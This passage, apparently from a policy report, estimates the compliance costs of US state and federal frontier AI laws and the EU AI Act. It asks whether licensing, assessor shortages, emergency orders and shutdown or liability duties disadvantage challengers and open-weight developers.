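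- **Paperwork.** SB 53 requires summaries of internal risk assessments about every three months, so the Commerce Department's 333 hours are a tolerable guide. At $101 an hour, a large developer would pay about $34,000 a year.
- **New York's fee.** If the oversight that large developers must help pay for cost $2 million a year, like California's Department of Justice staff, and five firms split the bill equally, each would pay $400,000.
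- **Illinois's annual audit.** The nearest available price is The Future Society's for an external evaluation at 10^26 FLOP, about $450,000. An audit of a company's safety framework is a different job, so the real price could be several times higher or lower.

These costs add up to about $880,000 a year for a large developer, or 0.6% of the cost of a training run at the threshold. A start-up with less than $500 million in revenue would owe only the basic duties. If its transparency report took 100 hours of outside help at $395 an hour, it would pay about $40,000. The revenue trigger thus reverses the usual pattern by making the large developer pay about 22 times as much as the start-up.

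### What the law adds to work already done

A law's compliance costs can entrench incumbents only to the extent that they exceed what developers would have spent anyway. The Commerce Department's rule required companies to report red-teaming results but didn't order any new tests. For a laboratory that had already tested whether its model could help with biological weapons, the rule would have added the cost of writing up the results but not the cost of the tests.

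The Future Society tried to count only added costs. It counted five evaluators in addition to the red-teaming staff it believed every affected company already had. That assumption is reasonable for OpenAI or Anthropic, but a new entrant may have no such staff. The estimate therefore understates the law's added costs for the firms that matter most to the entrenchment argument.

Suppose an entrant has to hire five safety researchers to reach the starting point The Future Society assumed. At the highest salary in its memo, about €425,000, they would cost $2.3 million a year. This would raise the entrant's total compliance cost from $1.5 million to $3.9 million, or 2.8% of the cost of a training run at 10^26 FLOP. The entrant would spend some of this money even without a law, since business customers are unlikely to buy an untested model.

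Incumbents can also spread some costs over several models, because a company needs only one quality management system however many it trains. On The Future Society's figures, a company that trains five models in a year at 10^26 FLOP has an average cost of about $1.2 million per model, compared with $1.5 million for an entrant that trains one.

The European code gives incumbents another small saving by exempting models from external evaluation if they are comparable to one already judged safe. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the information needed to show that two models are comparable is typically available only for models from the same provider. An incumbent could therefore use the exemption for a minor update, but a newcomer with no earlier model usually couldn't. On The Future Society's figures, the exemption saves about $450,000 at 10^26 FLOP,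 which is hardly decisive.

### The estimates side by side

The table compares an incumbent with a new entrant, each training one model exactly at the threshold. Percentages are shares of the final training run's cost, taken as $140 million for 10^26 FLOP and $14 million for 10^25 FLOP. For paperwork, the incumbent uses its own staff at $101 an hour and the entrant hires outsiders at $395 an hour. For the European duties, the incumbent spreads the cost of its quality management system over five models.

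| Cost | Basis of the estimate | Incumbent | New entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department reports, per year | Official, 333 hours | $34,000 (0.02%) | $132,000 (0.09%) |
| Same reports, first year | Three language models, 280 to 1,140 hours | $28,000–$115,000 (0.02–0.08%) | $111,000–$450,000 (0.08–0.32%) |
| Same reports, per year | Wan, no method given | $570,000–$815,500 (0.4–0.6%) | $570,000–$815,500 (0.4–0.6%) |
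| State laws together, per year | Illustration from borrowed figures | $880,000 (0.6%) | $40,000 (0.03%) |
| Draft EU duties at 10^26 FLOP, per model | The Future Society | $1.2 million (0.9%) | $1.5 million (1.1%), or $3.9 million (2.8%) with a new safety team |
| Draft EU duties at 10^25 FLOP, per model | The Future Society | $0.8 million (5.4%) | $1.1 million (7.6%), or $3.4 million (24%) with a new safety team |

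The entrant usually pays more to comply, but at 10^26 FLOP the difference is small compared with its other costs. In the hypothetical market where a rule drove out one of three firms, the rule had to raise fixed costs by about half. For a $140 million training run, that would be $70 million, about 18 times the highest figure in the table. An extra $4 million is unlikely to make a developer abandon a run for which it can raise $140 million.

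Supporters of regulation tend to assert that compliance is affordable without measuring its cost. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that compliance would cost a small fraction of what development does. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which discusses requiring developers to make a structured argument that their model is safe, accepts that this would raise costs but expects that the few covered companies could absorb them. The figures above mostly support these predictions at the American threshold.

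The European threshold is more worrying. A start-up that spends $14 million on its final training run might have to spend another $3.4 million on compliance, and low revenue would not exempt it. If its total development budget is $140 million, compliance adds only 2.4%, but the increase would be closer to 24% for a company that copies known methods and spends little on experiments.

Compliance could also account for a larger share of costs over time. *Certified Safe* (2024) projected that the cost of training a model as capable as one at the threshold would fall from over $150 million to $1 million by 2028. If that happened, a $1.5 million compliance bill would exceed the training cost.

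However, that comparison is misleading if the threshold is fixed. Much of the projected saving comes from more efficient methods, which would also bring the model's training compute below the threshold. If only the price of computing falls, a run at the threshold would cost $37 million in four years' time, and the same compliance bill would be about 4% of that. The bill would exceed the training cost only if the regulator kept lowering the threshold to catch equally capable models.

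### Costs missing from the estimates

The Future Society's estimate covers only evaluations, documents and quality management. Its largest omission is probably security, which the AI Act also requires. Ten security specialists on the same €425,000 salary would cost about $4.6 million a year. That would raise the entrant's total from $3.9 million to $8.5 million, or 6% of the $140 million cost of a training run at 10^26 FLOP. A sensible company would pay for some of this security anyway to stop rivals stealing its model, so the law adds only the cost of what its security standard requires beyond that.

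Delay could cost even more. If investors want a 25% annual return and testing delays a finished model's release by a month, the forgone return on a $140 million training run is about $2.9 million, before counting lost sales or any wait for official approval. The Future Society assumed more than five months of internal evaluation at this scale. If all of that came after training, the forgone return would be about $16 million, ten times the compliance bill it estimated. In practice, staff can test earlier versions while training continues, so the delay would probably be much shorter, though none of these estimates measures by how much.

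The cost estimates also omit legal advice for developers close to a threshold, who may need it even if they turn out to have no obligations. They leave out the cost of meeting slightly different rules in several places too, although one good safety framework could probably satisfy most of them. Omaar (2024) warned in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* that reporting who owns a model could be harder for open-source projects with many contributors, but didn't estimate the cost.

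Spending records would be much better evidence than these forecasts. Some companies completed a mandatory Commerce Department survey on the same subjects in January 2024, so they could have counted the hours it took. Neither the proposed rule nor the three trade groups' comments gave that number. Developers covered by SB 53 and the AI Act could now count the hours they spend on duties already in force. Ideally, they would separate new work from what they did before and report how many days compliance delayed each release.

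## How would a licence differ from disclosure and reporting?

Under a disclosure law, a developer can release a model as soon as it has published the required information, whereas under a licence it has to wait for a regulator, which may refuse. A long wait or a refusal could hurt a challenger far more than paperwork does, and the cost estimates for existing laws don't cover either one.

The most detailed federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would license the organisations that assess the largest AI developers, but it would let the developers release models without permission.

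### What permission adds

SB 53 requires a transparency report at release, so a well-organised company can write the report while finishing the model and lose no time. A licence to release a model would take extra time, because officials can't fully test the model until it exists.

Officials also need a standard, and any standard for catastrophic risk leaves a lot to their judgement. Under the text of the FRONTIER Act before the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer's precautions are acceptable if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Honest experts could easily disagree about whether a developer's precautions achieve this. In the bill, the standard only guides an assessor's report. If it decided licence applications, the same disagreement could determine whether a company has a product to sell.

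A refusal does the most damage to a company with one product. If officials refuse one application in ten, a start-up with a single model runs a 10% risk of having no revenue, whereas an incumbent that already sells five licensed models could keep selling those after a refusal.

Finally, the developer depends on whoever tests the model. Smith points out that machine learning expertise is concentrated in industry and academia, and is scarce in the federal government. He also describes the science of evaluation as in its infancy, and says leading developers still find safety problems after release. A licensing decision would therefore rest on immature tests and a small pool of experts, many of whom would know the incumbents' models best.

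### Only unequal waits widen the gap

Suppose an incumbent finishes a model on 1 January and a challenger finishes an equally good one on 1 May, four months later. Approval takes two months for the incumbent and five for the challenger. The models come out on 1 March and 1 October, so the challenger is seven months behind. If approval instead takes five months for both, they come out on 1 June and 1 October, and the gap is still four months.

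In general:

new gap = old gap + challenger's wait − incumbent's wait

A regulator that is equally slow with every developer delays useful products but doesn't change the technical gap between developers. If an incumbent is four months ahead of a challenger that is below the threshold, and only the incumbent has to wait three months, the gap shrinks to one month.

An extra three months of delay can stop a challenger from ever matching the incumbent's best model. If the incumbent releases a better model every six months, a challenger four months behind matches its best model for two months before the next release. With a delay of seven months, the challenger catches up with each model a month after the incumbent has released a better one.

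Waiting for a licence also costs money, even if every developer waits equally long. If investors want a 25% annual return, leaving a $140 million model idle for three months costs about $8.8 million. An incumbent can pay for this from sales of its earlier models, while a start-up may have to raise more capital.

A challenger's first application would probably take longer than one from an experienced incumbent, because its staff would be new to the process and the assessors would be unfamiliar with its methods. But a model that only matches one already on sale may raise fewer new safety questions, so officials could approve it faster. The net effect would depend on how the regulator treats comparable models.

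If training and release required separate approvals, the delays would add up. A challenger that waited three months longer for each would end up ten months behind. The delay could also grow with each new model if the challenger needed revenue from one to pay for training the next. A company that could afford to start the next training run while it waited would avoid this growing delay.

### Why cheap disclosure doesn't make a licence harmless

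The three state laws together might cost a large developer about $880,000 a year, or 0.6% of a $140 million training run. A three-month wait for a licence would cost ten times as much, and a refusal could waste the whole $140 million.

Even perfect spending records from California couldn't show the costs of waiting for a licence or being refused one, because developers there don't need one. The records could help estimate the cost of writing a licence application, but an applicant could spend very little on the form and still run out of money while waiting for a decision.

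Defenders of a licence who cite the low costs of disclosure also need evidence that officials would decide on applications quickly and predictably. Critics can't use the possible effects of a licence to show that today's disclosure laws entrench incumbents.

### The proposals for licensing and approval

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a short framework for AI legislation, which Smith describes as advocating a licensing regime for advanced models. The framework gave GPT-4 as an example of a covered model but set no compute threshold. It also covered high-risk uses such as facial recognition, so it could have required licences from companies far from the frontier.

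The same senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would bar developers from deploying a model above a threshold of 10^26 operations unless they take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Developers would have to give the department the information it requests, but the bill sets no pass mark. The bill is closer to compulsory testing than to licensing, although a long series of requests could still delay a release.

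The approval scheme in *Certified Safe* is the clearest example of compute-threshold licensing. It has four stages:

1. Before training, the developer applies for a Training Authorization. It describes the model, the timetable and the capabilities it expects, and the regulator verifies its safety and security measures.
2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
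3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card that sets the conditions for releasing it and the precautions that must continue afterwards.

The second stage is risky for a newcomer, which would commit $140 million to a training run before it knew exactly what requirements the model had to meet. An incumbent that had been through the process before could better predict them. *Certified Safe* itself lists writing specific requirements and designing reliable experiments among the scheme's main unsolved problems.

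| Proposal | Trigger | Step that needs approval | Who decides | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (2023) | Advanced general-purpose models, or high-risk uses | Not specified | An independent oversight body | Not specified |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | 10^26 operations | Deployment, conditional on taking part in testing | Department of Energy | No special route, so ordinary court review |
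| *Certified Safe* (2024) | A large compute threshold | Training, then deployment | A federal regulator | None in the scheme's summary |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | 10^26 operations | None, but the government can stop a model in an emergency | Secretary of Commerce | A hearing, then the federal courts in Washington |

Representative Josh Gottheimer proposed government review of AI models in 2026. Such a review is licensing only if the reviewers can block a release. In *United States*, a summary of the position in late November 2026, Tam lists evaluations before deployment among the bipartisan proposals in Congress and notes that none had become law.

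Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework she released in October 2026, would go much further. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), every AI company would need a charter and would have to be reapproved every ten years. A new federal authority would decide whether to charter companies worth less than $1 billion, and Congress would decide for the rest. High-risk systems would also need approval before release.

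The licensing requirement here depends on a company's existence and value, so even a start-up that trains no model near 10^26 FLOP would need permission. A start-up that investors valued at $1 billion would need a vote of Congress, and no court could order Congress to hold one. The framework would also be hard on incumbents, because it would stop companies from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, and would keep chartered companies out of search and social media. Those rules would presumably force Google to split up. The net effect on competition is therefore hard to predict, but the licensing system alone would be a much higher barrier to entry than any compute-based rule.

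### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the detailed rules. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of any tiers below it.

| Tier | Test | Duties the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations | A transparency report at each release, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
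| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | A published safety framework, an annual independent audit, registration, and a summary of risks from internal use about every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed organisation |

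The FRONTIER Act's revenue test for the middle tier is $50 million over three years, or about $17 million a year, whereas the state laws use $500 million a year. A start-up with $20 million in annual revenue and a $1.2 billion research budget would have only light duties in California. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would need a safety framework and an annual audit once its three-year revenue passed $50 million.

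An earlier draft of the legislation, from June, would have spared that start-up because it defined large frontier developers as companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the July bill, says the bill covers only a "handful of companies" and not start-ups (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). That is a fair description of the top tier, but the middle tier could cover some of the best-funded challengers.

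The spending test does help some newcomers. If a carmaker with $30 billion in revenue spent $300 million on its first frontier model, it would stay in the lowest tier, whereas SB 53 would immediately impose the full set of duties on it.

The FRONTIER Act also gives incumbents more opportunity to shape the standards than SB 53 does. SB 53 mostly lets a large developer describe its own approach. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to set minimum standards for every framework within 180 days and to review them each year. A framework must also explain how the developer adopts widely accepted industry practices, which today come mostly from the leading laboratories.

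One clause sets up a registration requirement, much like New York's, though it resembles a licence. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. But the statement covers only identity, ownership and contacts, and the Under Secretary has no stated power to reject an accurate one.

In the top tier, the assessor reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to describe how it is fixing any problems, and the assessor then has seven days to say whether the fixes are adequate. None of this delays a release. A developer with a bad assessment can keep selling its model, although it must publish a summary of the findings.

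The heaviest routine duties therefore fall on companies with billions of dollars in revenue. If the bill passed as written, its assessments would probably burden the leading developers more than those trying to catch up.

### Too few assessors

The FRONTIER Act licenses assessors, which it calls independent verification organisations. To get a licence, an assessor must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan that covers its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the methods become obsolete, or if a model the assessor verified turns out to lack adequate precautions, unless the assessor had warned of the problem and the developer ignored the warning.

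These rules make sense for safety, but they also reduce the number of eligible assessors, because most people who know how to test a frontier model work for a company that makes one, or recently did. The threat of revocation also gives assessors a reason to be strict with unfamiliar methods, which are more likely to come from newcomers. The bill partly offsets this by protecting licensed assessors from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct.

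The first developers in the top tier don't have to hire an assessor until a year after the Under Secretary licenses one that has capacity, so nobody is in breach if no suitable organisation exists. A developer that reaches the tier later has only 90 days, and the bill makes no express exception if every assessor is fully booked. The penalty is up to $1 million a day. A shortage would therefore be hardest on a challenger that has just reached the tier, though a company with $5 billion in revenue could probably outbid others for an assessor.

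The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress each year on how many licensed assessors there are, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out and whether they are independent. This should reveal a shortage reasonably early. But the office can only recommend changes, so a challenger waiting for an assessor would still need Congress or the Under Secretary to act.

The shortage would be much more serious if models needed approval before release. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply about 17 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028. If assessors could handle 20 a year, they would keep up in 2026, fall three behind in 2027 and end 2028 with 17 models waiting. The last of those would wait about ten months.

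An incumbent with several models takes several places in such a queue. If the incumbent submitted ten models in a year, it would use half of the assessors' capacity, and a rival with one model could end up behind all ten, even if the incumbent didn't intend to delay anyone.

### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, but only after the government finds an imminent catastrophic risk. This power covers every developer above 10^26 operations, including a start-up with no revenue.

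The Secretary would normally start with a provisional order, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger were too urgent to wait, the Secretary could issue the order first. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from that request to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. A provisional order would last at most 45 days.

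A final order requires a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. The developer can challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful, and can appeal that court's decision. A challenge doesn't automatically suspend the order, and courts can't review a provisional order before a final one exists, except on constitutional grounds.

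A provisional order followed by one final order could keep a model off the market for 135 days (about four and a half months). Because the orders apply to only one developer, the whole delay adds to its gap with the leaders. A challenger that was four months behind could end up eight and a half months behind, even if the final order isn't renewed. The challenger has a right to a court hearing, but that may not help much if it runs out of money first.

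These orders still threaten competition less than a licence would. The developer can release its model unless the government can justify stopping it, and the restriction ends if officials do nothing, whereas under a licence their inaction keeps the model off the market. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Investors might find one known procedure easier to price than a threat of improvised action.

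The AI Kill Switch Act takes a similar approach. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after receiving an incident report and consulting other agencies. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, twice the maximum civil penalty in the FRONTIER Act. But that bill covers only systems that have earned at least $500 million in a year, so it would exclude most start-ups.

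### The November rewrite

Representative Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two lead authors, outlined a new version on 19 November 2026. The July bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the new version would set a federal minimum and let more protective state laws survive. Trahan had not released its full text by late November.

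The July bill would bar states from requiring developers to obtain "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" before training or releasing a model, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk. California and New York therefore could not create their own licences. A federal minimum would presumably allow them to, because a licence is more protective than an audit.

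A challenger might also have to follow several sets of state rules on top of the federal ones. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports a warning from Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, that inconsistent rules can be especially costly for smaller businesses. CCIA's members have an obvious interest in a single rulebook, but the point is plausible for fixed costs. It is weaker while the state laws keep their $500 million revenue condition.

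*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that the rewrite would also expand incident reporting. Developers would have to make disclosures and undergo audits when they let AI do most of the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. These requirements would probably affect the leaders first, since they automate the most research. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

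### Which remedies would help challengers?

If Congress did want a licence, the most useful remedies for challengers would shorten their wait, because the delay would harm them more than the expense.

Scheduled threshold updates determine who needs a licence. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to review its compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years, but allows only increases, which take effect at least 180 days after publication. Up to two and a half years could therefore pass between one review and the next increase. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, it would grow about 56-fold in that time.

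Raising the threshold faster would exempt more challengers. A law could set the increases in advance. If the threshold started at 10^26 FLOP in 2026 and doubled every year, a start-up planning a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for 2028 would already know that it wouldn't need a licence. But this would be less safe, because dangerous models would fall below the threshold sooner. Under the FRONTIER Act's upward-only rule, officials couldn't lower the threshold again without new legislation.

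**Fast exemptions** would apply to developers above the threshold, before they join the queue. Officials could promise to decide within two weeks whether a new model is no more dangerous than one they have already approved. A challenger that is catching up would benefit most, since a comparable model is probably already on sale. If it waited two weeks while the incumbent's more advanced model had waited three months, a four-month gap would shrink to about a month and a half. The exemption would not help a challenger trying to overtake the leaders. Officials would have to compare safeguards as well as test scores, because equally capable models can differ greatly in how easily people can misuse them.

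**Subsidies for entrants** would help them prepare applications. A newcomer might spend $3.9 million on duties like Europe's, so covering that for ten entrants would cost $39 million. The money would make little difference to a company that can raise $140 million for training. Access to government testing facilities could be more useful, since it might also save time. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes the June draft's plans for a testbed where public and private laboratories would evaluate AI systems together.

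**Fees scaled to size** apply when the developer files its application, and they solve the smallest problem. Suppose a licensing office costs $2 million a year. If ten companies split the bill equally, each pays $200,000. If they pay in proportion to revenue instead, and their combined revenue is $100 billion, a start-up with $20 million in revenue pays $400. This is fairer, but even an equal share of $200,000 is only 0.14% of the cost of a $140 million training run. The FRONTIER Act requires its registration fees to cover the cost of administering registration but does not specify how companies should split it.

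**More assessors** would shorten the queue for testing. Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, wants a competitive market of independent verifiers. The June draft would also authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. At about $450,000 for each outside evaluation, that would pay for more than 200 a year, far more than the number of new models forecast. But the centre has other work to do, Congress doesn't always provide the money it authorises, and qualified assessors seem scarcer than money. Until there are enough assessors, limiting each developer to one model in the queue at a time would stop incumbents from filling it.

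**Decision deadlines** limit the remaining wait. With a 90-day limit, a challenger could wait at most two months longer than an incumbent that gets its answer in 30 days. Legislators would have to decide what happens if officials miss the deadline. Automatic approval protects the applicant but could let an unsafe model through, and officials may refuse doubtful applications just before time runs out to prevent that. They could also restart the clock by calling an application incomplete, which would work best against inexperienced applicants.

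Legislators may also lengthen the regulator's deadlines. *Certified Safe* notes that a 1938 law gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and that Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962 after the thalidomide disaster. A start-up raising money for a model it will finish in three years would have to consider whether an AI accident could lengthen its wait for a licence in the same way.

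## Do these rules weigh more on open-weight and decentralised developers?

Rules that require control over a model after its release are harder for open-weight developers to meet than for closed ones. A closed developer keeps its model on its own servers, where it can monitor use, change the model or switch it off. A developer that publishes the weights can do none of this with copies other people have downloaded.

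Faster decisions and lower fees would not help an open-weight developer if the licence came with conditions it could never meet.

### Which duties depend on custody

| Duty | Closed developer | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework or transparency report | Can comply | Can comply just as easily |
| Test the model before release | Can comply | Can comply, but should also test what users could do by modifying the model |
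| Protect the weights from theft | Must do so for as long as it keeps them secret | Must do so only until publication |
| Report serious incidents | Can look for them in its own records | Often depends on users or the press to find out |
| Monitor and block misuse | Can do so for every user | Can do so only on its own service |
| Correct a fault after release | Can replace the model for everyone | Can publish a new version, but can't make anyone switch |
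| Withdraw the model or shut it down | Can comply | Can't do so for downloaded copies |

The state laws mostly contain duties from the top of this table. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to describe how they protect *unreleased* weights, so it doesn't stop them from publishing a model.

A licence is more likely to depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Altman wanted an agency that could revoke licences, and *Certified Safe* would require precautions that continue after release. If officials revoked the licence of a published model, the developer would have to stop distributing it, but downloaded copies would keep working. Officials who know they can't undo an approval would probably want more evidence before giving it. An open-weight applicant could therefore wait longer than a closed one, even if the law treated them identically.

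### The shutdown duty in SB 1047

The burden on open-weight developers can depend on a few words, as it did in SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. The bill required developers to be able to shut down a covered model. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the AI Alliance, whose members include IBM and Meta, objected to an early version that seemed to extend this requirement to every derivative model. No developer could meet that requirement once third parties had downloaded the weights. No open model had reached 10^26 FLOP by then, but the group thought the bill would freeze open-source AI at its 2024 level.

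Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that the duty applied only to models in the developer's possession and promised to clarify the text, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) also assured the open-source community that the models it downloaded would contain no kill switch. But the definition in the committee's summary was still unclear, because it limited derivatives to those "controlled by a developer" and put no such limit on the covered model.

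As amended, the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to be able to shut down only their own training runs and their own copies of a model. This is no harder for an open-weight developer than for a closed one, so the amendment fully answered the objection about shutdowns.

### Who answers for a fine-tuned model?

Developers who build on open weights worried instead that a small modification might make them responsible for someone else's enormous model. The final bill treated a fine-tuned model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, adds that one person had to do all of that fine-tuning, so a start-up would not have had to count the unknown amount that others had done before it downloaded the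 model. Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors, but the bill's text supports him on this point.

At $2 per chip-hour, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, so the compute test was the harder one to meet. The bill would have sorted fine-tunes into three groups:

| Cost of fine-tuning | Approximate compute | Status of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Up to 7 × 10^24 FLOP | Neither a covered model nor, on a literal reading, a derivative |
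| $10 million to $42 million | 7 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP | A derivative, for which the original developer has some duties |
| Over $42 million | Over 3 × 10^25 FLOP | A new covered model, for which the fine-tuner has the duties |

The top row looks like a drafting mistake. Removing the safeguards from an open model takes little compute, so low-compute fine-tunes are the ones a safety law most needs to address. But the original developer's safety protocol would still have had to describe how its tests covered later modifications, including fine-tuning.

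These rules were generous to companies that fine-tune, since hardly any start-up spends $42 million modifying another company's model. The developer that published the original model bore the remaining risk.

### What remained in dispute at the veto

The final bill still required the original developer to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the model's derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes by a model, or something comparably grave. Unlike the duties to prevent unauthorised access and report incidents, the duty of reasonable care was not limited to derivatives that the developer controlled. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* objected that developers would have to answer for other people's fine-tunes under an unclear standard. According to SC Magazine,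 eight members of Congress warned in August that liability for downstream uses could discourage open releases.

Howard (2024) made the most sweeping form of this objection in April, in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*. He compares a model to a word processor or a web browser, whose maker can't ensure that nobody uses it to do harm. He argues that if the law makes the creators of general-purpose tools liable, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will create them.

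The bill's defenders could point out that it never demanded a guarantee. Brookings notes that even the earlier standard of "reasonable assurance" expressly did not mean certainty, and the August amendments replaced it with reasonable care. The final text also excluded harms that the developer's model had not caused or materially enabled, and harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

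Even so, an open-weight developer could have found it harder to show reasonable care. Courts were to consider, among other things, whether a developer's safety protocol was inferior to those of developers with comparably powerful models. If those developers were all closed, they could list account bans and round-the-clock monitoring, which an open-weight developer could not. For a model that cost $140 million in compute, the maximum civil penalty, on top of damages, would have been $14 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, and $42 million for a later one.

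Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that build or host open models, wrote to Wiener on 8 August, a week before the last major amendments, that the bill needed work to avoid harming the open-source community. In its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), Mozilla still warned of serious harm to open source when the bill went to the governor after those amendments. Meta's state policy manager told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the bill was very hard to fix by editing.

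In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost and could miss smaller, more dangerous ones. The message doesn't mention open source, so the veto did not settle whether the bill would have weighed more on open-weight developers.

SB 1047 was also not a licensing law, as the Assembly committee and *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) both noted. It prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but the developer judged the risk first and the attorney general could challenge that judgement later. Under a licence with the same standard, an official would judge the risk before release, and an open-weight developer would have to persuade that official that future modifications to the model would not make the risk unreasonable.

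### The European exemption and where it ends

The EU exempts open-source developers from some of its rules, but only for models below 10^25 FLOP. To qualify, a provider must release its model under a free and open-source licence and publish the weights and information about the architecture and use. It then doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) note in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* that the exemption excludes models that the provider monetises. Open-weight models whose licences restrict commercial use, such as Meta's Llama, may not qualify either.

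Open-weight providers have the same duties as closed ones once a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K3 is probably above that threshold, so Moonshot AI would lose the open-weight exemption if it placed K3 on the European market.

Developers can meet most of the stricter duties without keeping control of the model's weights. An open-weight provider can evaluate its model, and under the voluntary code of practice its duty to secure the weights ends when it publishes them. Reducing risk is harder for an open-weight provider. A closed provider can add a filter after it discovers a problem, while an open-weight provider has to build its precautions into the model before release and accept that some users will remove them.

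The EU's one-third test for companies that modify someone else's model is lenient towards start-ups that build on open ones. If K3 took 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a company could spend about $8.8 million on fine-tuning it before reaching the threshold of a third of that compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission's guidelines set the threshold for a model with systemic risk at a third of 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $4.6 million. An open-weight developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore lower the threshold for companies that build on its model.

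Some proposals would tighten these rules. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) recommends that American law count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because at about that point it measurably improves a model's general performance, by around 2%. The paper also recommends that regulators account for the compute developers save by reusing existing models, which it estimates at up to tenfold. Under that approach, a student model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train could count as 2 × 10^26 and cross the American threshold. This would make the threshold better at detecting capable models, but it would also close one of the cheapest routes for challengers to catch up.

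### The cliff near the frontier

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that exempting small models only moves the problem to models at or just behind the frontier, where open-weight developers suddenly face uncertain liability and have no clear way to comply. Closed developers can more easily satisfy licences, export controls and liability rules because they keep custody of their models. Standards of reasonable care are also based mainly on closed developers' practices.

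Suppose a closed developer and an open-weight developer both cross the threshold by increasing their training compute from 9 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If a licence requires them to be able to withdraw the model, the closed developer might pay a few million dollars to comply. For the open-weight developer, the threshold works as a ban on publishing its weights, and it may have to give up its whole business strategy.

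However, how much the burden jumps at a threshold depends on the duties. Under the three state laws, a start-up that crosses 10^26 FLOP takes on only the light duties, whether or not it publishes the weights. The jump is larger under the European rules, and it comes at a threshold that open-weight models have already crossed.

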